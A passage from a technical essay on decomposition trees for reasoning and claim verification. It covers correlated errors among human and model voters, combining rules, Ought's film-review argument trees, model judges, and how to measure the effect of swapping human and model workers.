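People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors, so taking a vote among people removes more of the noise. Kohli estimated that ten human votes on the sentence task and two similar tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

However, the comparison favours people because Kohli used the majority label of 100 people as the right answer. A mistake that most people make would count as correct, and a large enough human panel would be right by definition. The models' low figure is better supported, because their nine votes were worth 2.0 votes on a different task with fixed answers.

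People do share some errors. Almost nobody gave the expected answer to the everyday puzzle about stew and a stove, so a vote among people would not have produced it. An ambiguous subquestion can also mislead a whole panel, and so can seeing the items in the same order. Contact between voters creates more shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes earlier research in which seeing other people's predictions made a crowd less diverse and less accurate, and points out that something similar could happen when many people privately consult the same AI system.

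Voting on how to split a question failed for a different reason. In Turkomatic, where crowd workers built the tree, Kulkarni and colleagues found that adding voters did not improve the plans. Voters preferred more detailed plans, which had more points of failure. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a plan with four necessary steps works 81% of the time and one with ten works 60%. The longer plan looks more careful, and a voter who sees only the plan can't tell whether the extra steps make the work easier. When most voters share a preference like this, adding voters makes the worse plan more likely to win.

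Models have voted on splits with better results, but on an easier problem. In a small experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, model calls proposed ways to break up a long multiplication, and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every product of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six digits. The numbers of votes on splitting, answering and combining were all raised together, so the gain may have come mostly from better answers. A sound way to split a multiplication is also much easier to recognise than a sound plan for an essay.

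### Ways to reduce shared error

Experimenters who want a panel of different models do better to choose them by how they behave than by who made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their replies to 100 open-ended prompts compressed together, reasoning that texts produced in similar ways share more structure. Five-model panels chosen to be dissimilar gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than random panels of similar ability. In the example with 10% shared errors, that reduction would raise the 20-node tree's best chance of success from 12% to 15%. This gain is small, and adding a weak model for variety could easily cancel it.

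Varying the prompt is cheaper. It should help when a model's errors come from a particular wording or from favoring the option in a particular position, and Ding found that position explained part of GPT-4.1's agreement with itself. But varying the prompt can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Ding's students wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them (two or three students per question, on average). Kohli found that rewording the prompt for the whole panel didn't change the number of effective votes, but that experiment didn't test giving each voter a different wording. For an underspecified node, the variants have to be written from the parent's question, as in the paraphrase test.

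A separate checking node has the same weakness as a vote if the checker shares the worker's errors. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. In the study by Goel and colleagues, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

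Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two workers are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a worker and a checker who redoes the node are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of nodes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8%. Switching to a checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Halving the checker's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.3%. A more accurate checker is therefore usually more useful than an equally accurate one from another family. This fits Gorbett and colleagues' finding that pairing models across families made almost no consistent difference to how often both accepted a false claim.

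The most promising remedy is probably a panel of people and models, though the evidence is indirect. In the study of research abstracts, combining crowd labels with GPT-4's worked better than using either alone. On ARC puzzles, models' solve rates correlated more closely with one another than with people's. But people and ChatGPT were overconfident on largely the same sketches, so the benefit will depend on the task. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would provide more independent votes, and no published study seems to have tried them in a decomposition tree.

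A mixed panel also needs a suitable voting rule. With one person and two copies of a model, the copies decide the result whenever they agree. It is better to count all the copies as one vote and send the node to another person when the model and the first person disagree. The people must also work without a chatbot, or their answers are effectively a model's too.

### Estimating shared error

The experimenter can measure shared error on nodes with known answers. Each scored node goes to several workers of the same kind, either fresh calls to a model or different people. If x of the r answers at a node are wrong, the share of pairs in which both are wrong is

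$$b = \frac{x(x-1)}{r(r-1)}$$

Let B be the average of b over all scored nodes and w the overall error rate. The correlation between two workers' errors is then approximately

$$\varphi = \frac{B-w^2}{w(1-w)}$$

In the example with 10% shared errors, w is 0.2 and B is 0.111, so φ is 0.44. Under Kohli's formula, nine votes are then equivalent to about two independent ones, similar to the result for the real panel.

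The correlation doesn't determine how well a vote will do. Suppose instead that workers are always right on 64% of nodes, and on the other 36% they give the same wrong answer 56% of the time. The error rate is still 20% and φ is still 0.44. But as the number of votes grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 64% instead of 90%, which is worse than a single worker's 80%. Similarly, Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together.

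It is therefore important to count directly how often the most common answer is wrong on scored nodes. This takes a fairly large sample. If the majority is wrong on 10 of 100 scored nodes, the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 18%, and the chance of getting all 20 of 20 nodes right could be from 37% down to 2%.

Wrong answers do less damage to a vote when they differ from one another. To measure this for two models, Tieman and Markou ask each model every question five times and compare each answer from one model with each answer from the other, which makes 25 pairs per question. They divide the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose the right electricity price is €0.15, the first model answers €0.17 three times, the second model answers €0.17 four times, and all other answers are right. Then 12 pairs share the wrong answer and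 23 contain at least one wrong answer, giving 52%. The experimenter would add up both counts over all the scored nodes before dividing, and can do the same for a model and a group of people.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask about each claim separately. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since their answers are then consistent. It caught between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models, the data and how the verdicts were read, so finding few contradictions is weak evidence that the models share few errors.

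## When node errors change the answer at the root

Voting won't catch every wrong answer, but a wrong answer at one node doesn't always make the root answer wrong. Its effect depends on the combining rule, which is how a node turns its child answers into its own answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, requires a combining rule to return the right answer whenever the rule accepts the split and every child answer is right. The requirement doesn't cover cases where a child answer is wrong, so the same mistake can have very different effects under different rules that meet it.

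### Four combining rules

Under the strictest rule, the parent accepts a claim only if the workers accept every step below it. One wrong rejection is then enough to reject a true claim, while a wrong acceptance changes the answer only if the workers also accept all the other steps. Under the opposite rule, the parent accepts the claim if the workers accept at least one step. For example, if a town asks whether it qualifies for at least one of five grants, a single wrong acceptance is enough to produce a wrong yes.

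Suppose two judges each classify 80% of steps correctly when half the steps are sound. The trusting judge rejects 10% of sound steps and accepts 30% of unsound ones, while the cautious judge rejects 30% of sound steps and accepts 10% of unsound ones. Each claim has five steps. False claims have one unsound step when all five must be sound for the claim to hold, and true claims have one sound step when one is enough.

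| Rule | Judge | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold | Trusting | 59% | 20% |
| All must hold | Cautious | 17% | 2% |
| One is enough | Trusting | 98% | 83% |
| One is enough | Cautious | 80% | 41% |

If half the claims are true, which judge is better depends on the combining rule. Under the first rule, the trusting judge produces the right root answer 70% of the time and the cautious judge 57%. Under the second rule, these figures are reversed.

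The bus tree uses arithmetic, so an error's effect on the root depends on its size as well as its location. For each leaf, the table gives the answer that would bring the root to break-even if the other leaves stayed the same.

| Node | Answer | Break-even | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 6 million km | 5.71 million km | 4.8% lower |
| Diesel cost per km | €0.60 | €0.58 | 3.3% lower |
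| Consumption per km | 1.2 kWh | 1.33 kWh | 11% higher |
| Electricity price per kWh | €0.15 | €0.167 | 11% higher |
| Price difference per bus | €200,000 | €210,000 | 5% higher |

The diesel worker has the least room for error, at two cents. Errors can also cancel. If the diesel and electricity costs per km are both five cents too high, the saving doesn't change.

Under the fourth rule, a worker reads the child answers and judges what the parent's answer should be. No formula predicts how a wrong child answer will affect that judgement, so the experimenter has to plant wrong answers and see what the worker does.

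Some rules fall between these. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) had models split claims into parts and score each part from 0 to 1. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, because taking the lowest score makes the result sensitive to a single mistake. If four parts score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.3, the harmonic mean is 0.64. A cut-off of 0.5 would then accept the claim using the harmonic mean and reject it using the lowest score. The harmonic mean works better if the 0.3 was a mistake and worse if the fifth part is false.

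### Ought's argument trees

Ought used the all-must-hold rule in its 2020 experiment on film reviews, in which people who had not read a review judged an argument about it one step at a time. The expert who wrote each root claim was at least 90% sure whether it was true, and argued for it either way. A second expert added quotations against each step. A depth-0 tree had only the root claim. A depth-1 tree supported the claim with quotations, and a depth-2 tree supported it with subclaims that had their own quotations.

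The judges estimated how likely each step's claim was to be true, given the quotations or subclaims offered in support. At least four people judged each step. A program took a chosen percentile of their estimates (the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%) and passed the step if the result was above a chosen threshold. The root claim counted as true only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgements across 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps. Without evidence, the judges did no better than chance. After looking at the data, Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the tree accepts. The first three rows of the table show these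 fitted settings, and the others show alternatives at depth 2.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fitted) | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 (fitted) | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 (fitted) | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

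The depth-0 row suggests how much the fitting inflates the results. Those judges had no evidence, yet the chosen settings gave perfect precision because the tree accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. At depth 2, precision was 0.91 because ten of the 11 accepted claims were true. Even without fitting, a sample that small would be compatible with a true precision anywhere from 62% to 98%.

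The 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate anyone gave. With about 32 judgements per depth-2 tree, one pessimistic judge could get a claim rejected. If every judge had a 2% chance of rating a sound step below the threshold, 48% of true claims would fail for that reason alone. The number of judges also varied between steps, so some claims had more chances to fail than others.

Ought could not distinguish the accuracy of depth-1 and depth-2 trees, although depth 2 had two advantages. The experts had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees, and some depth-2 judges could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1. The sample of about 50 trees at each depth was too small to reliably detect the observed gap of four points. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 27 points.

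The judges disagreed widely about the same step and leaned towards "true". For most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Ought reviewed the nine false claims that passed at the 25th percentile and 50% threshold. In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked missing evidence, and in eight the steps were too complex.

One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no quotation showed this mismatch directly.

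At the same setting, 12 true claims failed, and better judges would not have prevented most of these failures. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of them. In six, the evidence was indirect, such as a paragraph that was positive overall but had no single sentence worth quoting.

### Which faults a model judge would share

Copies of one model would probably disagree less than Ought's judges did, so the choice of percentile would matter less. The threshold would still matter, and any shared errors would remain. Models can lean towards yes or no depending on the model and the wording, so a threshold that suits human judges may not suit a model.

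Models probably share the tendency to overlook missing evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system sometimes treated a statement with several parts as a single unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of its parts. The Chinese film claim had the same structure.

Models might also have trouble with rebuttals. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four model judges that could call the evidence conflicting, but they often chose a side when they should have used that label. Having each judge first list the evidence for and against the claim corrected 42% to 55% of these mistakes. One judge improved on 17 claims this way but wrongly called 11 others conflicting, so it had mostly become more likely to use that label.

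There is some evidence that models would do better overall. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people and models judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate between two AI systems. The models, which were told to imitate particular kinds of people, were right 78.5% of the time, and the people were right 70.1% of the time. But the judges saw a debate rather than a single step, and the models may already have known the facts.

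### Later trees with model judges

No published study seems to have repeated the film-review experiment with models. The closest studies use trees in which models both write and judge the arguments. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), a model wrote one argument for a claim and one against it. At depth 2, it did the same for each of those arguments. A formula then combined the arguments' scores. Asking the model directly, with or without step-by-step reasoning, was generally more accurate than using the tree.

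In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added a contest in which a judge model picks the stronger of two opposing arguments, and the result adjusts their scores. They tested the older method and the contest with five models on three sets of claims, using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised average accuracy by about one point with the older method and lowered it by about 13 points with the contest. Because the workers were the same, a researcher's conclusion about depth would have depended on the combining rule. This may be because a contest can give two equally strong arguments very different scores (0.7 and 0.4 in one example), which would make a wrong verdict low in the tree more damaging.

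The next table gives Wadhwa and colleagues' accuracy figures for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All the trees have depth 1 and use the contest.

| Claims from | 8B asked directly | 8B tree, 8B judge | 8B tree, 70B judge | 70B asked directly | 70B tree, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 54.5% | 56.0% | 63.6% | 76.0% | 69.0% |
| General reasoning | 58.2% | 59.2% | 71.4% | 81.0% | 75.8% |
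| Common misconceptions | 63.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% | 81.6% | 79.4% |

Trees helped the small model but hurt the large one, so the conclusion depends on which model is tested. Most of the small model's gain came from using the large model as a judge, and asking the large model directly worked better than every tree. These trees had no source text like the film reviews, so the models had to argue from memory. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge quotations.

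### When the choice of worker reverses the result

If one worker alone gives the right answer with probability s, a tree of n necessary nodes with independent errors does better only when node accuracy p satisfies

$$p > s^{1/n}$$

If a worker alone is right 70% of the time, a tree of four necessary nodes breaks even when workers are right at 91.5% of nodes. Decomposition looks harmful with workers who are right at 90% of nodes, because the tree is then right only 66% of the time, but it looks useful at 93%, where the tree is right 75% of the time. A three-point difference between workers is therefore enough to reverse the experimental conclusion. The break-even accuracy rises with the number of nodes, to 96.1% for nine and 98.2% for 20.

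The solo score has to come from the same kind of worker as the nodes. If workers who are right at 93% of nodes are right 80% of the time when working alone, their break-even node accuracy is 94.6%, so decomposition lowers their accuracy.

Splitting can be less useful to a strong worker than to a weak one, as Hu and colleagues found in fact-checking. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. When they split claims from Wikipedia into about four parts each, a weak checking model, AlignScore, improved from 54.8% to 56.9%, while a stronger one, MiniCheck, fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. They attribute the difference to the noise that splitting adds, such as vague pronouns and lost context. A weak checker gains enough from simpler claims to make up for the noise, but a strong one may not. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the stronger checker,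 found that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 when a claim counted as supported only if every part was supported.

The splitting method matters too. On longer texts, GPT-4o-mini gained two points with a method that produced about five parts per text and lost seven points with another that produced nearly nine parts.

There doesn't seem to be a universal solo accuracy above which splitting a task stops helping. *PACE* (2026) looked for a change at 45% across 235 set-ups with several cooperating models, and some of the studies it analysed showed no change at that level.

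A worker's solo accuracy also depends on the length of the task. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model a single worker whose accuracy falls as its text grows, and compare it with a series of fresh workers who lose some information at each hand-over. In their example, workers check a ledger, one transaction per step. With their illustrative figures, a single worker gets through 20 transactions without a mistake 57% of the time, while a series of fresh workers, each handling five transactions, does so 71% of the time.

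Anchan and Sen then measured both losses for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that splitting would do better beyond ten steps. It did at 20, 50 and 100 steps, though they didn't test any length near ten. Under their theory, splitting never does better for a model whose accuracy doesn't fall with length, so a study of the same ledger with a different model could reach the opposite conclusion.

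### Worker substitution

Worker substitution measures how much the choice of worker matters in a particular tree. The experimenter replaces a human with a language model, or the reverse, at chosen nodes and records whether the root answer changes.

Long before current language models, Parikh and Zitnick described in *Human-Debugging of Machines* how they replaced parts of a program that finds people in pictures with human workers. Recognising body parts was the program's weakest component, while replacing its spatial reasoning made no consistent difference. They found it difficult to give people exactly the information the program had. In one task, people scored between 34% and 50% depending on how the same data was displayed.

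In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers correct the output of each component in a program that writes captions for images. The first component listed words for what the image showed, the second wrote possible captions from the list, and the third chose the best one. On 1,000 images, 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the word list raised this to 68.0%, correcting the possible captions to 59.3%, and correcting the final choice to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The program's designers had expected the word list to matter more than the final choice.

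Improving one component's output sometimes made the caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed the incorrect word "computer" from the word list. The second component rated a bear in glasses as unlikely, and the new caption mentioned a person instead. Correcting a node in a tree can also make the final answer worse if its parent is adapted to a particular worker's mistakes.

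For most of these corrections, people could see the program's output, so the corrections measure the value of repairing a component. In worker substitution, the new worker does the node from the beginning, without seeing the first worker's answer.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, come closest to testing how node errors affect the root answer with current models. They split Twitter rumours into subclaims and labelled each one true, false or unverified. The labels came from PhD students, from the language model Qwen3-14B, or from a graph neural network, a smaller model trained for the task. Qwen3-14B always made the final decision about the rumour. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall.

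Qwen3-14B labelled subclaims better than the smaller model, with an F1 of 57% against 46%. But when each subclaim came with its own evidence, the final F1 was 60% with Qwen3-14B's labels, 58% with the smaller model's and 63% with the students'. The smaller model answered "unverified" for 35% of subclaims and Qwen3-14B for 16%, and Akhter and colleagues conclude that answering "unverified" does less damage than a confident mistake. This is plausible but uncertain, because the smaller model's final score varied by about 12 points between runs.

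For a decomposition tree, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one kind of node, such as all the nodes that answer directly. Keep the questions, instructions and other workers the same.
2. Run every tree with the original workers and save the answer at each node.
3. Run the trees again with fresh workers of the original kind at the chosen nodes. Reuse saved answers wherever a node's input can't have changed, and redo every node above the chosen ones. (If the chosen nodes split questions, redo everything below them as well.)
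4. Run the trees twice with the substitutes at the chosen nodes, redoing the same other nodes.
5. Count how often root answers differ between two runs with the original workers, between two runs with the substitutes, and between one run of each kind.

The effect of the substitution is the rate of change between the two kinds of worker minus the average of the two rerun rates:

$$\text{effect} = D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA}+D_{BB}}{2}$$

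Here A is the original kind of worker, B is the substitute, and each D is the share of paired runs with different root answers. Both rerun rates are necessary. Suppose a tree returns yes in 70% of runs with people at the chosen nodes, and in every run with a model. Two human runs differ 42% of the time, two model runs never differ, and a human run differs from a model run 30% of the time. The average rerun rate is therefore 21%, and the effect of replacing people with the model is 30 − 21 = 9 percentage points. Using the human rerun rate alone would suggest that the replacement has no effect, because 30% is less than 42%.

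A person and a model at a parent node may treat the same wrong answer from a child node differently, so it is worth substituting in both directions, with models at some nodes of a human tree and people at the same nodes of a model tree.

### How many trees to run

Suppose rerunning either kind of worker changes 10% of root answers. The table shows roughly how many trees are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a higher rate of change after substitution, at the 5% significance level.

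| Root answers changed by substitution | Trees needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 60 |
| 20% | 200 |
| 15% | 690 |

An experiment needs more trees to show whether the substitutes make the root answer more accurate, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 12% of root answers go from right to wrong and 8% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by four points, and detecting that fall takes about 1,000 trees. McNemar's test, which Akhter and colleagues used to compare their set-ups, works well here because it counts only the answers that changed between right and wrong.

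Testing whether the substitution reverses an experimental conclusion is even harder. To find out whether depth helps models more than people, an experimenter must test both depths with both kinds of worker. If accuracy is around 70%, detecting a ten-point difference between people and models in the benefit of depth takes about 660 trees in each of the four conditions. At 32 judgements per tree, as in Ought's experiment, the deeper human condition alone would require about 21,000 judgements. Using the same questions in all four conditions may reduce the number of trees needed.

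A small study can find large effects but can't rule out modest ones. If a substitution changes none of 50 root answers, the true rate of change could still be as high as 6%.
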